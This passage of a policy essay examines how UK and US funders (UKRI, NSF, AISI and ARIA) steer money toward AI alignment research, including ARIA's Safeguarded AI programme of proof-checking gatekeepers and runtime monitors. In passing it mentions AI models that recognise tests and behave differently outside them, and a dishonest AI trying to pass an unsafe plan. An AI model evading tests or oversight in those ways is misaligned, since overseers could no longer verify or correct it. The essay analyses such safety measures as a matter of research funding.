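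Some councils' figures, however, suggest cuts to curiosity-driven research. Grove reports that the MRC has £113 million for it in 2026–27, whereas its previous plan promised close to £200 million a year. The figure for BBSRC, the biology council, falls from over £150 million to £112 million. UKRI says that cross-council programmes will make up the difference. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs that the old spending had also split roughly 50:25:25 between the three purposes, but that an exact comparison would be too laborious. *What is happening with UKRI funding and the STFC cuts?* (Rathbone, 2026), published by the Campaign for Science and Engineering, a lobby group, objects that outsiders cannot check whether curiosity-driven research is protected without such comparisons. UKRI may well be right about the overall total, but it has not given researchers a good way to confirm it.

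Early in 2026 the MRC, the BBSRC and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) paused applications to some of their grant schemes while UKRI reorganised. The MRC's pause was due to last until at least the summer. Mark Hanson, a biologist at the University of Exeter, said that even a one-year delay would be "immensely damaging", because laboratories would lose trained staff they could not easily replace. A stable annual total is little help to a researcher whose contract ends during the pause. In *Open letter from Ian Chapman to research and innovation community*, Chapman promised new opportunities later in the year and expected to complete the reorganisation by the start of the 2027–28 financial year.

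The Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which funds particle physics and astronomy and runs large laboratories, had a more serious problem. It must bring its annual costs £162 million below forecast by 2029–30, and it asked project leaders to model cuts of 20%, 40% and 60%. Its head, Michelle Dougherty, linked an expected 30% drop in grants to the government's wish for more applied research. Chapman blamed higher energy bills, unfavourable exchange rates and overambitious plans, and said the buckets were a separate matter.

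Chapman explains why costs rose, but not why UKRI decided to meet the increase almost entirely with savings. STFC's core budget rises only from £835 million to £842 million, while UKRI's total rises to almost £10 billion. As Rathbone argues, UKRI could have given STFC more and another programme less, so its choice not to was a decision about priorities, even if nobody in government made it.

### Did Kendall breach the principle?

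Liz Kendall, the science secretary, defended the new approach in a November 2025 speech covered by Times Higher Education (*Kendall*, 2025). She set aside £8 billion of UKRI's £38.6 billion for national priorities and £14 billion for curiosity-driven research. She said that Haldane's committee had wanted independent bodies to carry out public research, away from the daily demands on officials, and that people had later mischaracterised this as a rule that research should be completely separate from policy goals. She argued for a middle course, in which government, business and civil society choose promising areas together.

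Kendall was right that the 1918 report contains no ban on setting priorities. She also has a good case that she did not breach the Haldane principle, since Willetts allowed ministers to ask for work on national priorities and nobody has shown that she chose a project or a researcher. Her case is weaker on the proviso that priorities should not crowd out other work. The curiosity bucket's share of the first three buckets falls only modestly over the period, from 51% to 48%, but the paused schemes and the cuts at STFC made the shift feel much larger to those affected.

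She compared the policy to Britain's Olympic programme, which funded the sports most likely to win medals and rose to second place in the 2016 medal table. The comparison fits alignment poorly because the field has no agreed way to measure success.

Jones criticises the policy but agrees with much of it. He called the change the biggest upheaval in UK government research funding since the 1980s. He thinks an elected government may legitimately set broad aims for research, and he credits Vallance with the expertise and motives to do it well. But he told Grove he was less confident that a future government would use "these new powers over research so wisely". Reform UK was then leading the polls, and Grove noted that the party modelled itself on a US administration that had tried to slash research spending.

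The legal powers date from 2017, but the machinery for using them is new. Under UKRI's *2026 budget allocations*, a single UKRI-wide programme replaces the councils' separate efforts in fields such as AI. A minister who once had to persuade several councils to take AI seriously can now change one line in UKRI's budget. Charlotte Deane, the head of EPSRC, oversees the AI programme, and John Womersley, a former head of STFC, worries that such double roles will create conflicts of interest. Chapman wrote of "clear direction from government" to do fewer things better, and did not mention section 102. If UKRI responds that readily to a minister's wishes, ministers may rarely need the formal power.

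### Three orders for £100 million

Section 102 would almost certainly allow a science secretary to order UKRI to spend £100 million on alignment. The minister would have to consider the Haldane principle, the balance between the councils and the block grants, and any advice from UKRI, but an order to fund a topic doesn't decide any individual proposal. If spent in a single year, the money would take up 70% of the AI research budget for 2026–27, or a quarter of the budget for 2029–30.

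The order would fit the 2010 convention better if the Treasury supplied new money. Jones cites the UK's quantum technology programme as a precedent. The idea came from outside the councils, but ministers gave the councils extra funds and let experts and peer reviewers decide where the centres should be and which groups should join. He calls this "steering" rather than "directing".

An order to spend the £100 million on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models as they produce their answers, would probably also be lawful, because the Haldane clause protects decisions on proposals and not the choice of approach. By convention, though, ministers should leave this choice to the council. The convention is sound because a minister who chose the approach would be taking a side in a scientific dispute, possibly on the advice of whichever researchers had the best access to the department.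 A narrow order can also amount to choosing the recipients, since peer reviewers would have little left to decide if only three British groups could spend the money well.

An order to give the £100 million to one named laboratory would plainly break the convention, and it is the most likely of the three to fail in court. If nobody had evaluated the laboratory's plans, the minister would need a convincing reason for departing from the principle. A minister who commissioned an expert evaluation first would have a much stronger case, because the Act does not require researchers to make the final choice.

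Jones's precedent is the graphene centre at Manchester, which predates the Act. The government decided both to create the centre and to put it in Manchester. Jones considers this a breach of even the weak form of the principle, but a minor one, because Manchester's Nobel prizewinners for work on graphene would have won any competition. No British laboratory has as clear a claim to lead alignment research.

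A minister could avoid the problem by calling the laboratory a national facility. Ministers already approve large facilities, and Willetts suggested in Times Higher Education's *Outside the ring-fence, beyond Haldane* (2013) that the principle did not apply to decisions on large capital spending. The minister could also pay for the laboratory from the department's own budget, which is subject only to the ordinary rules on public spending. ARIA, which has a separate legal footing, is not subject to UKRI's rules either.

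If ministers can order spending on alignment, they can also stop it. Jones's greatest worry in 2017 was that a government would instruct funders to abandon whole areas of research, as he feared would happen to climate science in the US. This worried him more than favouritism towards one university. A minister who thought alignment a distraction could direct UKRI to spend nothing on it, and the Haldane clause would do little to protect researchers, because UKRI would have no proposals to evaluate.

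## How do peer-review councils steer money toward alignment?

If a science secretary ordered UKRI to spend £100 million on alignment, a council would probably turn the order into grants through a directed call, in which the council sets the topic. Councils also write directed calls without a minister's order. In February 2023 the NSF opened one for a $20 million programme on the safety of "learning-enabled systems", its term for systems that use machine learning, such as a self-driving car or a medical tool. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the text of the call, describes the process from start to finish.

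### Six steps of a directed call

| Step | What the funder controls | What outside reviewers control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Subject, budget and partners | Nothing, unless the funder consults them |
| Solicitation | Who may apply, what a proposal must contain, what is out of scope | Nothing |
| External review | Choice of reviewers and criteria | Their opinion of each proposal |
| Panel | Who sits on it | How proposals compare with one another |
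| Award | The final choice | Nothing further |
| Reporting | What grant-holders must report, and to whom | Nothing |

The solicitation, which tells researchers how to apply, can greatly narrow a topic. NSF accepted proposals only from US universities and nonprofits. In each of two annual rounds, it planned up to five grants of up to $800,000 and up to four of up to $1.5 million. Awarding all nine at the maximum would have used the year's entire $10 million budget. Staff were to return without review any proposal that lacked one of four required sections.

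A programme officer, who is a scientist, engineer or educator on NSF's staff, usually sends each remaining proposal to between three and ten outside experts. Applicants can suggest reviewers or name people they would rather avoid. The experts apply NSF's two permanent criteria, the potential to advance knowledge and the potential to benefit society. In this programme they also applied four criteria that NSF wrote for the call. A reviewer who disagreed with NSF's idea of safety could say so, but was still supposed to judge the proposal against it.

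NSF's reviewers only advise. A program officer weighs their opinions along with other factors and makes a recommendation to a division director, who accepts or rejects it. An officer could therefore pass over a well-rated proposal because two others already covered its subject. This process assumes that reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones before the work begins, which is far from certain.

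After the award, the funder has much less influence. Grant-holders report once a year and attend an annual meeting, and NSF can delay later payments if a report is missing. But NSF wrote no technical milestones into this call, so its officers, unlike a DARPA programme director, had no set point at which to stop or redirect a project.

### How a donor helped to set the topic

A quarter of the programme's planned money was private. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The third partner was Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of Open Philanthropy's giving. NSF said the programme built on the three organisations' "joint goals".

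The partners' influence came almost entirely at the first two steps. NSF ran the review and made the awards, while the partners could "only observe". Their employees could not join a proposal, even as unpaid collaborators, or write a letter supporting one. But the partners could read the proposals, the reviews with names removed, the panel summaries and, later, the grant-holders' reports. That information is valuable to a donor that finds most of its grants through its own research. The donor could, for instance, fund a group that NSF had narrowly rejected. An applicant who knew that the donor could read the proposal might also write it with the donor in mind.

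NSF planned to add three public dollars to every private one, so the donor helped steer four times what it paid. One objection is that a subject without a rich patron gets no such help. But NSF published the arrangement and kept control of the awards, and few public funders supported alignment in early 2023. Such partnerships are likely to become more common. According to FAS's *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*, NSF created a hub in 2024 to make co-funding with philanthropies simpler and more transparent.

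The partners seem to have wanted somewhat different things. Open Philanthropy was worried about advanced AI. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), which came out of a meeting of the programme's grant-holders, NSF started from the safety of robots and other autonomous machines. The phrase "learning-enabled systems" was broad enough to cover both concerns.

### What counted as proof of safety

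NSF accepted that it may be impossible to check a learned system on every possible input, so it asked for guarantees based on systematic tests in "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" conditions. Each proposal had to explain in plain English what safety meant for the whole system, state its assumptions about the system's surroundings, offer a technique for establishing how safe the system was, and plan how to validate that technique. Applicants for the larger grants had to experiment on a real system.

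For a delivery robot, the safety statement might be that it hits a pedestrian less than once in ten million road crossings. The assumptions might include dry pavements and a top speed of 6 km/h. Researchers could estimate the collision rate in a simulation where far more children run into the road than on any real street, then check the simulation against tests on a closed track.

The requirement that a language model never deceive the people supervising it is easy to state, but researchers have no agreed way to measure deception. The assumptions are even harder to justify, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it. And if the worry is about models more capable than any that exist, researchers have no real system to experiment on.

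NSF did not exclude such work. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent, which is a fair description of misalignment, and it welcomed methods for inspecting a model's internal logic. But robotics researchers could meet its standard of proof much more easily than alignment researchers could. In one project that Tucker describes for the University of Illinois, researchers let a learned controller run an autonomous system while that controller performs well, and switch to a simpler, more dependable one when safety requires it. The safety guarantee comes largely from the simpler controller, and alignment researchers have no equally trustworthy substitute for a superhuman model.

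NSF also ruled out proposals that improved safety mainly by improving ordinary performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. The rule was a sensible attempt to avoid paying for capabilities research, but it would not have excluded all of it. A method that made models follow instructions more reliably would probably have qualified, even if companies mainly used it to sell better chatbots.

### What NSF bought

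NSF made 11awards totaling $10.9 million in the first round, in 2023. Judging by NSF's short summaries, two of them clearly address alignment.

| Universities | Subject | Alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Theoretical assurance that generative AI will keep to its intended behaviour | Yes |
| UCLA; Illinois | Verifying and enforcing safety constraints on AI that generates sequences, such as text | Yes |
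| Wisconsin | Detecting data unlike the training data | Partly |
| Princeton | Monitoring robots and intervening when necessary | No |
| Virginia Tech; Berkeley | Power systems in rare or unexpected events | No |
| Michigan; Arizona State; Ohio State | Safety guarantees for reinforcement learning | No |
| Pennsylvania | Reinforcement learning for robots, with mathematical guarantees | No |
| Illinois; South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt to unexpected changes | No |
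| Pennsylvania; Berkeley | Learning safely in unknown environments | No |
| Virginia | Stress tests for self-driving software | No |
| Nebraska; Augusta | Measuring the safety of autonomous systems | No |

A looser definition of alignment would include more of these projects, since a robot that learns to avoid people is also doing what its makers intend. But most of these researchers assume that an engineer can write down the goal, and ask whether the system will still meet it in unfamiliar conditions. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, for example, concerns accidental failures such as collisions with cars, bicycles and pedestrians. Alignment researchers worry more about a capable system that ends up pursuing a different goal.

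The Wisconsin project is the hardest to classify. *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* (Li and Zhu, 2025) gives the example of a driving model that labelled an object outside its training data as a billboard, with 95% confidence, and predicted that it was safe to keep driving. This is a failure of competence, but one of the project's three strands deals with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and the researchers have also studied how those models fail on unfamiliar images.

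The average award was about $990,000. If the two alignment projects each received that much, roughly $2 million of the first round went to alignment. The donor's share of a round was about $2.5 million, so a donor interested only in alignment could have funded as much alignment work by paying the two groups directly. But Open Philanthropy described its purpose more broadly, as finding ways to guarantee the safety of machine learning systems, and all 11 projects fit that description.

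The standard of proof is one plausible reason so few alignment projects won. Another is that the call mostly reached people who already worked on autonomous machines. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* notes that most of the programme's researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines run by software) or formal methods, which use mathematics to verify that software is correct. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) reports that one robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania had members on two of the 11 winning projects. Only someone with access to the rejected proposals, as Open Philanthropy had, could know how many alignment researchers applied and lost.

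### The second round and the archive

The second deadline was 16 January 2024. CPS-VO, a website for researchers in cyber-physical systems, lists two of the resulting grants, both running from October 2024 to September 2027. In one, Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University tests and repairs the software of autonomous vehicles in near-collisions. The other, which involves Georgia Tech, combines two kinds of machine learning to improve safety. The warning in its abstract that "static coverage provides only limited assurance when exposed to unprecedented conditions" is copied word for word from the solicitation. The solicitation certainly affected how these researchers described their work, but the abstract is weak evidence on whether it changed what they did.

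Other projects won grants too. The ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the agenda for the grant-holders' meeting in February 2025, lists 21 short talks. Six of the speakers came from universities with no first-round award, so NSF probably funded at least six projects in the second round. Two of their talks sound like alignment. Sandhya Saisubramanian of Oregon State spoke about bringing an agent's norms into line with people's, and Daniel Brown of Utah spoke about learning a reward (the goal a system is trained to pursue) when it is uncertain what that goal should be. Two out of six would be a higher proportion than in the first round, but talk titles are weak evidence of what the projects study.

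At the meeting, researchers found that they had no single concise definition of safety. One of the four working groups discussed how people might attack AI agents and what might prevent those attacks, although NSF had excluded research on protecting systems against adversaries. The organisers had invited specialists in language models and machine learning theory to broaden the discussion. AI changes quickly, and after two years the solicitation written in early 2023 no longer matched what its own grant-holders thought important.

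The programme's web page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, is now labelled "archived", which means that NSF no longer accepts proposals. NSF probably didn't cancel the programme. It had planned only two rounds, and HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, a copy of the federal listing, dates the archiving to 15 February 2024, a month after the last deadline and before the second-round grants began. The larger first-round grants could run for up to four years, so some of the work may continue into 2027.

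### AISI borrows the councils' reviewers

AISI used a similar process for its Systemic AI Safety Grants, which the UK government announced at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The grants focused on society's resilience to AI, including how hospitals, courts, banks and workplaces can use the technology without serious disruption. EPSRC and Innovate UK, both parts of UKRI, led the evaluation.

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 300 groups applied for grants. Over 150 external reviewers cut the list to 82, and an expert panel then assessed those for merit and potential impact. Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group and a member of EPSRC's council, chaired the panel. AISI then chose 20 projects, each with up to £200,000 for about a year's work. The grants cost at most £4 million, and fewer than 7% of applicants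 succeeded. The process used more than seven external reviewers per grant, which is a lot of effort for such small sums.

AISI made the first and last decisions. How much the last one mattered depends on how many proposals the panel recommended. If the panel backed 25 of the 82, AISI had little left to decide, but if it backed 60, AISI chose most of the portfolio itself. NSF's officers have similar discretion. Unlike NSF, AISI does research in the same field and has its own views about what is promising. That may well make it a better judge, but it also gives applicants a reason to propose what AISI already likes.

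One of the 20 projects, "AI and Hard Choices", is clearly about alignment. In it, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, both at Oxford, are studying how AI systems should choose between two options when neither is better and they are not equally good. Perhaps four more come close, because they study how AI agents behave, for instance when running a computer's operating system or playing competitive games with one another. The others cover subjects such as disinformation during emergencies, AI in judicial decisions, and the privacy of people near someone wearing smart glasses.

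AISI asked for research on resilience, not alignment, and the programme delivered it. Similarly, NSF asked for rigorous guarantees and attracted researchers who knew how to provide them. In both cases the awards followed the wording of the call more closely than any general concern about advanced AI. A council that wants alignment research would have to put alignment in the call's title and, more importantly, accept the kinds of evidence that alignment researchers can produce.

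### What open calls have funded

In an open call, the council doesn't ask for alignment research, so a grant for it shows that a researcher wanted to do the work and that reviewers thought it good enough. NSF has made several such awards for work on the behaviour of generative AI.

NSF's *Controlling Generative Models* is the award closest to alignment, and gives Cornell $594,753 for 2025 to 2028. It concerns text and image generators whose unpredictable outputs keep them out of fields such as healthcare, where a chatbot might give a patient false information. NSF's *Evaluation Concepts for Assessing and Improving Large Language Models* provides $300,000 towards a joint project on whether models' answers are factual, informative and safe.

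Two more awards went to early-career researchers. NSF's *A Safety-Aware Learning Framework for Identifying and Mitigating Risks in Human-LLM Interactions*, worth $349,875, studies patients who rely too heavily on a model's advice or are unintentionally influenced by it towards unsafe decisions. The other award gives Xiaolong Ma $500,000 over five years to keep generative models from producing explicit material, according to the University of Arizona's *NSF CAREER awardee protects AI users from harmful content*.

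These four awards total about $1.7 million, less than two average grants from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. They are examples rather than a full count, and all are American, so they don't show what UKRI or the European Research Council funds. All four address problems that people already have with today's models, and only the Cornell project comes close to alignment.

Applicants may prefer problems they can study now. Those more interested in future systems can also ask a philanthropic donor, who is likely to need less persuading than a panel of computer scientists from every branch of AI. Reviewers' attitudes to unfamiliar ideas could matter too. Whatever the cause, an open call helps alignment in one way that the NSF's directed call doesn't, by letting applicants argue for their own standard of evidence. This helps theorists with good arguments about systems that don't exist yet, because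 they don't have to fill in a compulsory "Validation" section.

A council can also pay for equipment, which helps researchers without choosing their questions. NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared platform on which US researchers can examine the internal computations of large language models. According to NSF, academics had no such access before. The grant is nearly as large as the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and it works much like the free licences for laboratory mice. Another NSF award pays for shared tools to evaluate the safety of language models, including collections of data, models, and known attacks and defences. Its recipients also plan a public challenge in which other researchers will test and help improve the tools.

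## How does an ARPA-style agency steer, and what did ARIA do with alignment?

An NSF officer can pass over a well-rated proposal but has little say in the work once the grant begins, whereas a programme director at an ARPA-style agency shapes the work from before anyone applies until the last payment. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave one such director £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 as an attempt to change how the world deploys powerful AI. By late 2026 the programme was spending its money on verification tools and secure software.

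### What a programme director controls

The US set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later became DARPA, in 1958 to avoid further technological surprises after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) compares DARPA with ARPA-E, the US energy department's version, and finds four features in common.

Both agencies are organised flexibly. They report to the top of their departments, have few layers of management and can hire outside civil service rules. Directors come from universities, companies or elsewhere in government and stay for three to five years. At DARPA, directors can get millions of dollars to a researcher almost overnight.

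Directors also design their own programmes. At ARPA-E, a new director may spend half of a three-year contract talking to researchers and holding workshops before asking the agency's leaders to approve an idea. The resulting programme usually has a numerical target. In 2010 ARPA-E started a programme on storing electricity and funded only ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. The battery industry later adopted that figure as a benchmark, so the director influenced companies that ARPA-E never funded.

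Directors then choose the projects. DARPA's managers don't need outside reviews to do this, and ARPA-E's treat them as advice. If ARPA-E had selected projects by review scores alone, it would have rejected about half of those it funded between 2009 and 2015. Directors also build teams, for instance by introducing an academic to a company that might sell the result.

Finally, they manage the work. Researchers report every quarter, and a director can rewrite milestones, change a budget or cancel a project. At ARPA-E, project budgets grew more often than they shrank. How closely DARPA manages projects has varied a good deal. In the 1960s and 1990s it mostly picked good people and trusted them. Under Tony Tether, its director from 2001, it set milestones and ended projects if the teams missed them. Academic researchers' share of DARPA's money fell by half during that period.

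Azoulay and colleagues argue that this system moves the freedom to explore from the researcher to the director. Of the five freedoms that make up scientific autonomy, researchers give up most of their choice of problem and some of their choice of method and collaborators. They can still reach and publish their own conclusions, although a team that finds halfway through that its approach won't work may lose its funding by saying so.

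The paper also proposes that the four features work best together, since an agency that lets one person choose risky projects must also let that person stop them. That is plausible but untested, and all four authors had worked on an official review of ARPA-E.

### Does alignment suit the model?

According to Azoulay and colleagues, the ARPA model suits a mission with measurable goals, a young technology with plenty of room to improve, and a market that fails to put good ideas to use.

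Alignment meets the market condition, since rivals can copy a company's safety methods. It partly meets the technology condition. Debate, for example, is an existing alignment technique that few people have worked on and that could improve a great deal. But some alignment questions, such as why a trained model ends up with one goal rather than another, look more like the basic science that the paper excludes.

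It is hard to set measurable goals for alignment because nobody can measure how well aligned a model is. The paper gives the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to transform understanding of the human brain, as an example of a poor fit for the ARPA model, because nobody can measure how well scientists understand a brain. If a director cancelled every alignment project that failed to reduce a model's recorded misbehaviour, the surviving projects might be those whose models had learned to recognise the test.

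A director can get round this by picking a measurable part of the problem. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who designed Safeguarded AI, picked mathematical proof. A proof either passes a checker or fails, so it makes a good milestone. The choice also committed the programme to the kinds of safety that can be stated mathematically.

### ARIA's distance from ministers

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* gives ARIA the freedom to act on such a bet. The government had planned to invest £800 million in ARIA, which the policy background to the Act calls a "unique and independent funding body". Under the Act, ARIA may give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but carries a high risk of failure. ARIA can cite this provision if anyone treats a failed project as evidence of waste.

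Ministers decide how much money ARIA gets. They can also give it directions on grounds of national security, but the Act gives them no general power like section 102, which lets them direct UKRI's spending. A science secretary who wanted ARIA to spend more on alignment could therefore ask, or offer a bigger grant. One who considered advanced AI a threat to national security might try the security power instead. Ministers can dissolve ARIA, but only after its first ten years.

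Ministers can also find out what ARIA is doing. Section 6 of the Act requires ARIA to give the secretary of state information, including information it has promised to keep confidential, unless data protection law forbids it. The public has no such right, because Parliament exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act. The government argued that answering requests would burden a small agency. A House of Lords briefing records that MPs generally welcomed ARIA but questioned its accountability, particularly this exemption.

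ARIA instead sends Parliament an annual report, most recently *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026), and the government's chief auditor examines the accounts. ARIA also publishes lists of its awards. Those for Safeguarded AI include £994,424 to Zeroth Research for 15 months (ARIA, 2025) and £186,017 for six months to Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks develop during training (ARIA, 2026).

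These records show who received money, but not why they were chosen or who was turned down. The exemption also has an odd gap, because it doesn't cover environmental information. ARIA's *Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (“EIR”) Request* (2025) is a reply, sent on 18 November 2025, to someone who asked how the agency was meeting its duty to protect biodiversity. Ten days later ARIA announced that it had cancelled an £18 million competition, but nobody had a legal right to see the papers about it.

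Azoulay and colleagues see the same weakness in the US agencies. A director answers to the head of the agency, but usually leaves before anyone knows whether the programme worked. The main check on directors is their reputation among the researchers they will later work with.

### A gatekeeper for a water tank

Suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The tank overflows above 100 cubic metres, and the taps lose pressure below 20. One way to make the AI safe is to train it until it reliably does what the town intends. Dalrymple's programme took another route, in which the AI may operate the pump only after it has produced a proof that its plan is safe. The proof has four ingredients:

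- **A world model.** Each minute the town uses between 2 and 4 cubic metres. The pump adds 5 when it is on and nothing when it is off.
- **A safety specification.** The tank must always hold between 20 and 100.
- **A plan.** The AI proposes to run the pump whenever the tank holds less than 60.
- **A certificate.** If the tank holds between 56 and 63 now, it will hold between 56 and 63 a minute from now.

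A simple program can check the certificate by looking at two cases. If the level is below 60, the pump is on, so the tank gains between 1 and 3 and can't pass 63. If the level is 60 or above, the pump is off, so the tank loses between 2 and 4 and can't fall below 56. The same reasoning applies every minute after that, so a tank that starts at 60 never leaves the safe range, whatever the town does within the model's limits.

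The gatekeeper is the program that makes this check and blocks the AI if the check fails. A simpler backup controller can run the pump in the meantime. Unlike a test, the proof covers every pattern of demand that the model allows. The AI's motives also matter much less, because a dishonest AI cannot get an invalid proof past a sound checker. Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is very hard, so people can use an AI's speed without trusting it.

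ARIA wanted to do this for power grids, clinical trials and telecommunications networks. For most of these, the guarantee would be probabilistic, such as a limit on how much the AI's action could raise the chance of harm compared with doing nothing. The demonstrations also had a political purpose. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann describes the original aim as building consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers. A misaligned AI would then have no approved way to act on the world without a proof.

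### Who got the money

The programme had parts for theory, software, machine learning and applications. The table shows what ARIA planned and what happened to it.

| Part | Task | Teams | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for world models, specifications and certificates | 22 | 15 active and 7 closed in August |
| Platform | Software to store and check proofs, and ways for people to review them | Several | Larger budget and wider scope |
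| Social questions | Who decides which risks are acceptable, and who oversees the tools | Several | Still part of the programme |
| Machine learning | Training AI to write the models and proofs | Up to 5, to prepare bids for one £18m award | Cancelled |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for particular industries | 9 | Second stage dropped; cybersecurity call instead |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, lists the 22 theory teams by name. They include two independent researchers, a small company, and university groups in Italy and Estonia, a much wider mix than NSF's call allowed. ARIA chose the teams' joint task, which was to produce a single dissertation-length definition of the languages that the rest of the programme would use, but each team could bring its own mathematics.

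Most of the projects concern category theory, probability or software verification. Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" is the most recognisably about alignment. The August 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* marks it and six other projects as closed, without giving reasons. The contracts may simply have ended.

The nine application teams had begun by April 2025, and Oxford led two of them, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

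### What a proof leaves out

Someone can accept every step of the tank proof and still doubt that the town would stay supplied. If a pipe bursts and the tank loses 9 cubic metres a minute, the level falls from 60 to 20 in ten minutes even with the pump on. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that no pipes burst.

Safeguarded AI's answer is to keep comparing the world with the model. A monitor would detect that demand had passed 4 and hand control to the backup. This helps, but the operators learn only that the guarantee has lapsed, and the backup still has to cope with the leak. A designer could also make the model more cautious. The tank model already gives a range for demand without assigning probabilities to the values, and the programme's theorists are developing much richer versions of this idea. But if the range runs up to 9, no plan for a pump that adds 5 can pass, so the gatekeeper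 blocks everything. The designer therefore has to choose between a guarantee that fails in rare conditions and one that is too strict to use.

People are harder to model than tanks. A gatekeeper for a chatbot that advises patients would need a mathematical model of how patients react to advice, and nobody has one. Ammann hopes to extend the tools to epidemiology and economics, but says the goal there may have to shift from showing that a model is correct to showing that it is consistent.

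The specification can also be incomplete. The tank's specification doesn't mention water quality, so a plan that filled the tank with dirty water would pass. Ammann acknowledges in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that no proof can be better than its specification and the assumptions behind that specification. The programme pays for tools that help people discover what they forgot to ask for, partly by showing them unexpected cases that the specification would allow. These could help, but somebody still has to turn what people intend into something a machine can follow, a difficulty alignment researchers would recognise.

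Finding proofs is also difficult. The tank's state is a single number, whereas a neural network that runs a power grid deals with thousands. Ammann concedes that a conventional proof for such a system may not be feasible. The proposed solution is to train a second network to find a certificate that serves the same purpose as the 56-to-63 range, and to have a small, trusted program check it. AI has made this reply much more convincing since 2024.

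The most damaging doubt was whether people would have to use gatekeepers at all. A gatekeeper offers little protection if anyone can get an equally powerful AI without one. ARIA had hoped that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available. In a 2026 update to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA said that progress in AI had falsified that hypothesis.

### Stopping an £18 million award

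ARIA planned to give the largest single award to a non-profit that would train AI models to write world models and proofs. It wanted the winner to have strong governance and security. It paid up to five teams to prepare full proposals over three and a half months. In November 2025, shortly before the deadline, it cancelled the competition.

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, describes how this happened. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not select nobody. The last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought companies would soon produce most of the abilities he had planned to pay for. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" It had not occurred to Dalrymple that he could stop so close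 to the deadline, but he quickly agreed. They called the chief executive, who readily approved.

This is roughly how Azoulay and colleagues say an ARPA-style agency should work, except that directors usually stop a project because the team has missed its milestones. Here the applicants hadn't missed any, and the decision didn't depend on the quality of their proposals. If Dalrymple was right about the technology, even the best proposal would have been poor value.

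The way ARIA made the decision also put researchers' trust at risk. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the ARPA model depends on researchers' willingness to share unpublished ideas with the agency, and that an agency can lose their trust. Several teams had spent months on plans that ARIA then declined to read. ARIA had paid them for the preparation, which helps, but a good team might hesitate to enter its next two-stage competition. The interview gives only ARIA's side.

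### A new director and a new thesis

ARIA soon also dropped the second stage of the applications work, which would have put AI in charge of physical systems, but let the existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as programme director.

The May 2026 thesis moved the £18 million to verification tools. It judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and replaced that aim with "societal resilience", meaning software and infrastructure that can withstand a world full of capable AI. Ammann argues that AI agents now write software far faster than anyone can check it. The programme, which ends in late 2027, will build free tools that let large numbers of agents write both software and proofs that it works.

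ARIA started with cybersecurity, offering £20 million in May 2026, about a third of the programme's budget, for security software with machine-checked proofs. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), explains why the agency thinks AI has made such software practical. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. On a more recent benchmark of 12,504 specifications, ordinary AI models wrote verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

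ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" at about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each. One team might build a verified version of SSH, the program administrators use to log in to most of the world's servers. The teams would work in eight-week cycles. A blue team would build and verify for six weeks, a separate "red team" would try to break the result for a week, and the blue team would spend the last week studying the attack and choosing its next target.

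ARIA's staff must approve every target, so they can redirect a team about six times a year, whereas NSF's grant-holders report once a year. ARIA's terms require teams to publish all their specifications and proofs. Outside experts review the proposals, but the director leads the selection and weighs how the projects fit together.

The call set a decision deadline of 31 July 2026 and a start date of 1 September. On 3 December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still said the agency would announce the successful teams "in the coming months". The teams may already be at work, but ARIA had not named them, and nobody can use freedom-of-information law to ask. For a second batch of blue teams, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gives a deadline of 31 October and a decision date of 30 November. A team from that batch starting in January 2027 will have time for at most five full cycles before the programme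 ends.

### Correction or drift?

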